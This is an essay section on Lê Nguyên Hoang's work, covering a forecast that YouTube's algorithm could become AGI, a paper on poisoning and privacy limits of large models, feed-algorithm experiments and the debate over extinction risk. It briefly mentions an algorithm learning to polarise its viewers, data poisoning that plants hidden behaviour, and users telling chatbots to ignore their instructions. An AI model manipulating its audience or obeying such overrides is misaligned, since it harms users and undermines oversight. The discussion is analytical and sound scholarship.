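### Could YouTube's algorithm become an AGI?

According to *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, a LessWrong post from early 2021, Hoang also worked on Tournesol because he believed that YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching AGI level in about ten years. The forecast is second-hand and has no exact probability, but Hoang gave feedback on the post and answered a comment under it, so he could have corrected it.

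The post gives three reasons to take the idea seriously. Better recommendations earn YouTube more money, its algorithm can learn from an enormous number of videos showing almost everything people do, and Google can pay for very large models. Such an algorithm might also learn to change its audience, for example by making viewers more polarised so that they look for more polarising videos. One commenter objected that the algorithm could recommend polarising videos simply because individual viewers tend to keep watching them, without any model of how this changes society.

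A second commenter thought the economics made it unlikely. GPT-3 cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the commenter expected powerful AI to need a model several orders of magnitude larger. A YouTuber made perhaps 1 to 3 cents per advertisement view. If running the algorithm already cost a tenth of what it earned, a model 100 times larger would cost ten times the current revenue, and better recommendations might not bring in that much more money. The commenter became less sure while writing this, because GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than GPT-2 and far better.

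The same commenter also objected that YouTube wasn't trying to build an AGI, and that some other company with plenty of money was and would probably get there first. Others asked how far a system could get if it could neither redesign itself nor make its own videos. Hoang answered the question about making videos by saying that YouTube has so many that one close to what the system would make probably exists already.

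The ten years run until about 2031, so the forecast could still come true. But in late 2026 it looks wrong about where AGI would come from. General-purpose models lead, and the companies building them have aimed at general ability from the start. These models are even useful for research on the mathematics behind Tournesol. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) used GPT-6 to find an example suggesting that one of its error bounds is close to the best possible. The objection about rivals has held up well, but the one about cost is harder to judge because the price of running a model of a given ability can fall quickly. If Google ran YouTube's recommendations on one of its general-purpose models, the forecast might become literally true, but the general ability would have come from elsewhere.

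The LessWrong post also argues that Tournesol would be useful even if the forecast was wrong, because researchers could use its data to study how AI systems learn human values from judgements that include mistakes and attacks. This is a better argument for the project because it doesn't depend on a prediction about YouTube.

### The case that large models cannot be both accurate and secure

Hoang soon made a broader claim about all large models. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022), which he wrote with seven co-authors, argues that nobody can make these models highly accurate while also protecting them well against attacks. It focuses on leaks of private information and on data poisoning, which corrupts a system by adding false or malicious data to what it learns from. According to a footnote, Google's approval system had long stalled the paper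 because of one author's second affiliation.

They assume that large models have three features. First, the models learn mostly from data that ordinary users produce, because there isn't enough checked text. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books have perhaps 10 trillion. In a decade, a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce about 100 times as much text as all those books. Some user accounts are fake, and Facebook removed 6 billion of them in 2019 alone.

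The models also need a vast number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and they memorise much of their training data. Finally, honest users differ greatly from one another. Asked to complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time, some will write Roger Federer and others Serena Williams. An attacker's malicious answer may therefore look like honest disagreement.

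At each step of training, the software uses each user's data to compute a direction in which to change the model's parameters, then moves them in roughly the average direction. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore study the simpler problem of how well any method can estimate the average of the honest users' contributions without knowing who is honest.

In a group of ten users, one is malicious. Nine submit −1 and one submits +1. If the attacker submitted +1, the honest average is −1. But the attacker may be one of the nine, trying to make an honest but unusual user look suspicious, in which case the honest average is −7/9, or about −0.78. Any method must give the same answer in both cases because the data are identical. The best it can do is choose the midpoint, which is wrong by 1/9 in either case.

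The general proof works the same way. Suppose there are N users, f of them are malicious, and every contribution is a list of numbers (a vector) within a distance Δ of zero. Then no method can guarantee a squared error of at most:

f² Δ² / (2(N − f)²)

The guarantee gets worse with more attackers or more variety among honest users, because greater variety allows a larger Δ. The result depends on this variety, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite proofs that training can be secure when most users are honest and each supplies enough data of the same kind.

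They then apply it to a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. If Δ grows with the square root of the number of parameters, the squared error cannot be guaranteed to stay below about a million. (This uses a slightly sharper version of the formula, without the 2.) The figure is so large partly because of the units. A squared error of a million is a distance of 1,000, and Δ is a million, so the error is 0.1% of Δ. That might make no noticeable difference if it were spread evenly over a trillion parameters, but it might matter a great deal if an attacker could concentrate it on what the model writes about one vaccine. The theorem doesn't show which case is more realistic.

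They make a similar argument about privacy. They adapt a 2017 result to show that if a method guarantees differential privacy, one of the remedies in Hoang's roadmap, its error must grow with the number of parameters. Under the same assumption about Δ, accuracy requires far more users than parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need many more users than the number of people who have ever lived.

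These proofs are about estimating averages, and their extension to large models is argued rather than proved. A method that resisted poisoning in every learning problem would have to resist it when estimating an average, so no such method can exist. But a developer only needs a method that works for one model and one collection of data, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. The theorem also lets attackers submit any vector they like, whereas in practice they usually supply data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that bad data can do as much harm as arbitrary vectors under certain conditions, but it covers much simpler models than a modern language model.

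Their criticism of existing defences is more practical. Developers can train a model further on cleaner data or give it written instructions to behave well, but neither is guaranteed to work, and users had already got round such instructions by telling chatbots to ignore them. Testing can't cover everything either, since 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have continued to find that small amounts of malicious training data can plant unwanted behaviour in large models. This supports the warning about poisoning but doesn't show that every defence must fail.

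The paper also helps explain why Hoang's politics changed. In his roadmap, he had said that safety measures must not reduce performance much, or developers would not adopt them. He and his colleagues now argued that securing models would greatly reduce their accuracy. If both claims are true, developers will secure their models only if someone forces them to.

In the 2023 revision, El-Mhamdi and colleagues asked regulators to presume that large models break the law until their developers prove otherwise, much as makers of aircraft and medicines must show that their products are safe. They wanted better ways to certify who supplies data, and public databases of human judgements like Tournesol's. They also called for a moratorium on deploying and selling large models at scale. It would have covered any model with the three features they described, including the recommender systems that Hoang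 had hoped to improve with small tweaks in 2020. Hoang continued this more political approach in his later book *La dictature des algorithmes*.

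## Since 2023: algorithms as a threat to democracy, and the dispute over long-term risk

Hoang wrote his next book, *La dictature des algorithmes*, with the French video-maker Jean-Lou Fourquet, and Tallandier published it on 21 March 2024. Hoang and Fourquet (2024) argue that algorithms dangerous to humanity have controlled people's attention for a decade while everyone ignored them. They mean recommender systems, which multinational companies or authoritarian states control and which, they say, serve only to hold people's attention for profit. They link these systems to isolation, compulsive use of social networks, worse mental health, mass online harassment, political polarisation, information warfare and calls to hatred. They think the damage to democracy and human rights is already serious.

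In 2019, Hoang mostly worried about harmless-looking objectives with harmful side effects, but by 2024 he was just as concerned with who sets the objective. This improves on the earlier argument, because a recommender could do exactly what its owner wants and still be bad for everyone else.

The charge that recommenders only chase profit doesn't fit both kinds of owner, though. An authoritarian government may gladly lose some viewers if fewer people see a video of a protest. Even for companies it is a simplification, since YouTube says it also surveys viewers about how satisfied they were. (It may do so because satisfied viewers come back.)

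The book seems to have drawn much less published criticism than Hoang's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Reactions to his work since then have mostly been short and friendly. In a LinkedIn post, *L'IA n'est pas sans danger*, Maisonneuve (2026) credits him with helping people understand the invisible damage that recommendation algorithms do to democracies. Waag's *Science4All*, an entry in a media-literacy guide, describes his videos as more technically ambitious than most French-language material on AI and says viewers will be able to explain "radicalisation pathways" to a worried parent. Both show that his message has spread, but they take the harm for granted and so don't help establish whether he is right.

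### What a democratic algorithm would be

Hoang and Fourquet call for more democratic algorithms. Hoang's working example is Tournesol, which the podcast Le Futurologue introduces as a participatory research project for democratic recommendations. Hoang and colleagues divided Tournesol's scoring software into six fairly independent modules, partly so that outsiders could contribute. He also co-founded and runs Calicarpa, which sells training and advice on machine learning security.

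*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) includes proposals to make recommenders more democratic through both individual and collective control. Users could instruct a recommender in plain language, or choose among audited ranking algorithms and compare the feeds they produce. Communities could publish feeds based on their shared values, and a "daily algorithm ballot" would let users vote on temporary priorities such as boosting local news.

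Giving each user more control would help someone who wants to stop watching videos at two in the morning. It would do much less against vaccine rumours, because a parent who distrusts vaccines could choose an algorithm that recommends videos against them, and other people's children might catch measles. With a vote, those children's interests can be taken into account, but a majority can also influence what everyone else sees. Tournesol is closer to a vote, although its contributors judge individual videos instead of general priorities.

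Tournesol's contributors are also volunteers, and nobody elected the trusted users whose scores set the scale for the rest. This hardly matters while people install the browser extension by choice, but it would matter a great deal if a government required YouTube to use Tournesol's scores. Calling the system democratic would then be an overstatement. Choosing contributors by lot, as some countries do for juries and citizens' assemblies, would make them more representative but would cost far more than relying on volunteers.

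Tournesol also needs a way to reach people who have never heard of it. In *Assurer nos libertés à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, a note for France's national digital council, Alombert (2024) favours both recommendation by citizens and the "unbundling" of social networks, which would make platforms open some of their functions, such as recommendation, to outside providers. A YouTube user could then choose Tournesol's ranking inside YouTube. Alombert argues that the state should limit the platforms' power before it tries to control how citizens use them. Hoang had also turned to regulators by 2023.

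The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their recommenders, including risks to civic discourse. But this requirement doesn't give users a vote on how a feed works.

### How much do feeds change people's politics?

In 2020, Hoang's critics asked for evidence that a different algorithm would change what people believe. The Facebook experiment he cited had measured only the words people typed. Researchers have since run experiments that come much closer to answering the question.

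*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest experiments on feed algorithms. During the 2020 US election campaign, the researchers replaced the ranked feed of some consenting users with one that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the site. They saw fewer uncivil posts, but more posts about politics and more from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the researchers detected no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. Meta, which owns Facebook, had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed may have been milder than usual.

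An experiment on X helps explain why switching an algorithm off might do so little. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some questions. They were roughly 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and more inclined to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and to side with the Kremlin on Ukraine. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had almost no effect on political attitudes. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the researchers switched the ranking off.

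The X result is better evidence for Hoang's view than anything he had in 2020. It also weakens the Facebook result as an argument against his view, since people who had used the ranked feed for years may already have changed. But the effects on X were modest, and neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Another experiment did change that dislike. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US campaign. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The change is small, but the researchers compare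 it to about three years of ordinary growth in hostility between American parties. The experiment supports Hoang's belief that small tweaks can help, though it can't show whether the change lasts.

The evidence that YouTube leads viewers down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos is weaker than the media-literacy guide suggests. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations on a site that resembled YouTube. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on their policy views, at least in the short term. Other researchers have concluded that YouTube's algorithm leads partisan viewers to more moderate videos, and that viewers' own preferences explain most of the differences in what they watch.

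*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) examined instead what YouTube recommends to someone with no viewing history. Between 17 January and the first round of the French presidential election on 10 April 2022, the researchers' software ran more than 12,000 browsing sessions. Each time, it started afresh in YouTube's French national news section, picked a video at random, watched for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose four more. At each step it recorded the other videos that YouTube recommended. The approximate counts at the start and end of the sessions were as follows.

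| Source of recommended video | First video | Fifth video |
|---|---|---|
| Television channels | 96,000 | 74,000 |
| Radio stations | 63,000 | 50,000 |
| Online news sites | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Print press | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| YouTube creators, including politicians | 51,000 | 65,000 |

Recommendations of news organisations fell by 28.6%, and those of YouTube creators rose by 27.5%. Figeac and colleagues conclude that the algorithm disproportionately favours creators and politically engaged videos over established journalism. Their numbers support a shift towards creators over a session. But news organisations still received most of the recommendations in this table, about 80% at the first video and about 70% at the fifth.

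Among politicians' own channels, nearly all the recommendations went to the far left or the far right. Figeac and colleagues, who class Jean-Luc Mélenchon as far left, report 444,116 recommendations for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, compared with 643 for the centre, 480 for the moderate left and 292 for the moderate right.

These totals can't all be right, because politicians are a subset of YouTube creators, and the sample sizes in the study's own regressions imply only about 303,000 recommendations for all creators. The same regressions include about 88,000 recommendations for the far left and 15,000 for the far right, together about 8% of all recommendations in the audit. Even with these lower figures, the two extremes outnumber the three moderate groups by about 100 to 1, so the imbalance remains, though its size is uncertain.

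It is harder to say how much of the imbalance the algorithm caused. Mélenchon may have posted more videos, or more popular ones, than moderate candidates, and Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the algorithm's choices from the supply of videos. They also gave political labels only to politicians' own channels, so a television station's interview with a centrist minister would count as television. The imbalance was present from the first video, which doesn't fit the idea that recommendations gradually become more extreme. After a far-left video, the odds of another far-left recommendation were about seven times their baseline, but over a whole session the share of extreme politicians rose only slightly.

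These studies make it hard to claim that feeds are politically harmless, but they don't show anything close to a dictatorship. The measured effects on opinion are small or absent, and most people keep their party whatever the algorithm does. A supporter of Hoang could answer that an experiment that changes one person's feed leaves the rest of society unchanged. If politicians become angrier because anger gets more views, everyone hears the angrier speeches, including people in the control group and people who never use social media, so a comparison between the groups would miss this harm. The argument is plausible but would need testing, perhaps by comparing countries or regions before and after a platform changes its ranking. The experiments also provide no evidence about the isolation and harassment that Hoang and Fourquet describe.

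### What Hoang says about long-term risk

People who worry about the present harms of AI often also claim that the danger of human extinction from AI is exaggerated and that talking about it diverts attention from harm already under way, though someone can hold any one of these views without the others. Hürriyet Daily News' *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate* reports that critics, including the former longtermist Émile Torres, call longtermism dangerous and say that an obsession with extinction distracts from problems such as data theft and biased algorithms. *AI and the falling sky* also argues that headlines about existential risk divert attention from immediate threats.

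Hoang clearly believes present harms are grave. He doesn't seem to have attacked longtermism by name in writing, though he also publishes many French-language videos, which are harder to search. The arguments of Torres and other critics should therefore not be attributed to him.

There is also little sign that he came to see the long-term danger as exaggerated. As late as early 2021, he reportedly thought that YouTube's algorithm would probably become an AGI. Tallandier's description of Hoang and Fourquet's book presents recommendation algorithms as the civilisational issue of the century, which suggests he is comfortable with large claims about AI.

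The Swedish mathematician Häggström, who sympathises mainly with the safety side, sets out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) the claims someone would have to reject to dismiss existential risk from AI. He argues that people can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, that they may do so fairly soon, and that such a machine may pursue very different goals at humanity's expense unless somebody makes sure it shares human values. Hoang and El Mhamdi had taught much of this reasoning in their 2019 book. To show that Hoang changed his mind about the danger, a reader would need to find him rejecting one of these claims.

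Hoang comes closer to the complaint that long-term risk distracts from present harms. In 2020, he objected to effective altruists' "contempt for short-term agendas", and in the 2024 book he and Fourquet say that people are looking elsewhere. That doesn't necessarily mean people are looking at AGI instead of YouTube.

His demands in 2023 also differed from those of the best-known campaign about advanced AI. In March of that year, an open letter called for a six-month pause on developing more powerful systems (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The pause would not have stopped companies from selling their existing models or using their existing recommenders. Hoang and his co-authors wanted a moratorium on deploying and selling large models at scale, which would have covered those recommenders. Someone worried mostly about AGI might find this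 moratorium too weak, because a laboratory could keep training a dangerous model as long as it didn't sell it.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms usually assume that the total attention paid to AI is fixed. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI a month, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms. If extinction stories rise to 40 and the total stays at 100, stories on present harms fall to 60. But worry about extinction may also convince the editor that AI matters, and if the total grows to 150, stories on present harms rise to 110. Häggström makes the same point in general terms and concludes that only evidence can settle which effect is larger.

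The pause letter and a second open letter about extinction, both from the spring of 2023, provided a rough test. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) examined several measures of the attention and resources going to present harms after interest in existential risk surged. According to Häggström's summary of the results, AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of that year. But ChatGPT had also made AI famous, which could have raised interest in all AI topics, and present harms might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

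Experiments avoid this difficulty. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with the problems that AI ethicists study. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then said how worried they were. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

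This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about legislators and research funders, whose time and money are more limited than a survey respondent's ability to worry about several things at once. None of these studies tested whether talk of extinction reduced attention to recommender systems. Chatbots may also have drawn attention away from recommenders, regardless of whether anyone worried about AGI.

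Hoang's complaint in 2020 was about a much smaller group, for whom the trade-off is more real. An effective altruist who spends a year working on AGI alignment can't spend the same year working on YouTube. But this alone doesn't make the choice a mistake. Hoang would still have to show that the year on YouTube does more good. His critics had asked for that comparison, and the experiments on feeds only begin to provide it.

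French-speaking advocates of work on AGI risk seem to have published little in direct reply to Hoang. His clearest exchange with people who share their worries was cooperative. He had contributed to a LessWrong post on recommenders, which helped bring his case to readers who mostly worry about AGI. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, which is sceptical of that risk, similarly argues that work on present problems can also reduce longer-term existential risks.

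Häggström would like AI ethicists and AI safety researchers to unite against "accelerationists", who think the greater danger is that caution and regulation will slow AI down. He also advises safety advocates to rely less on longtermist arguments in public, because appeals to the distant future can make the risk sound less urgent. Hoang and El Mhamdi had already sought a similar alliance through their 2019 book.
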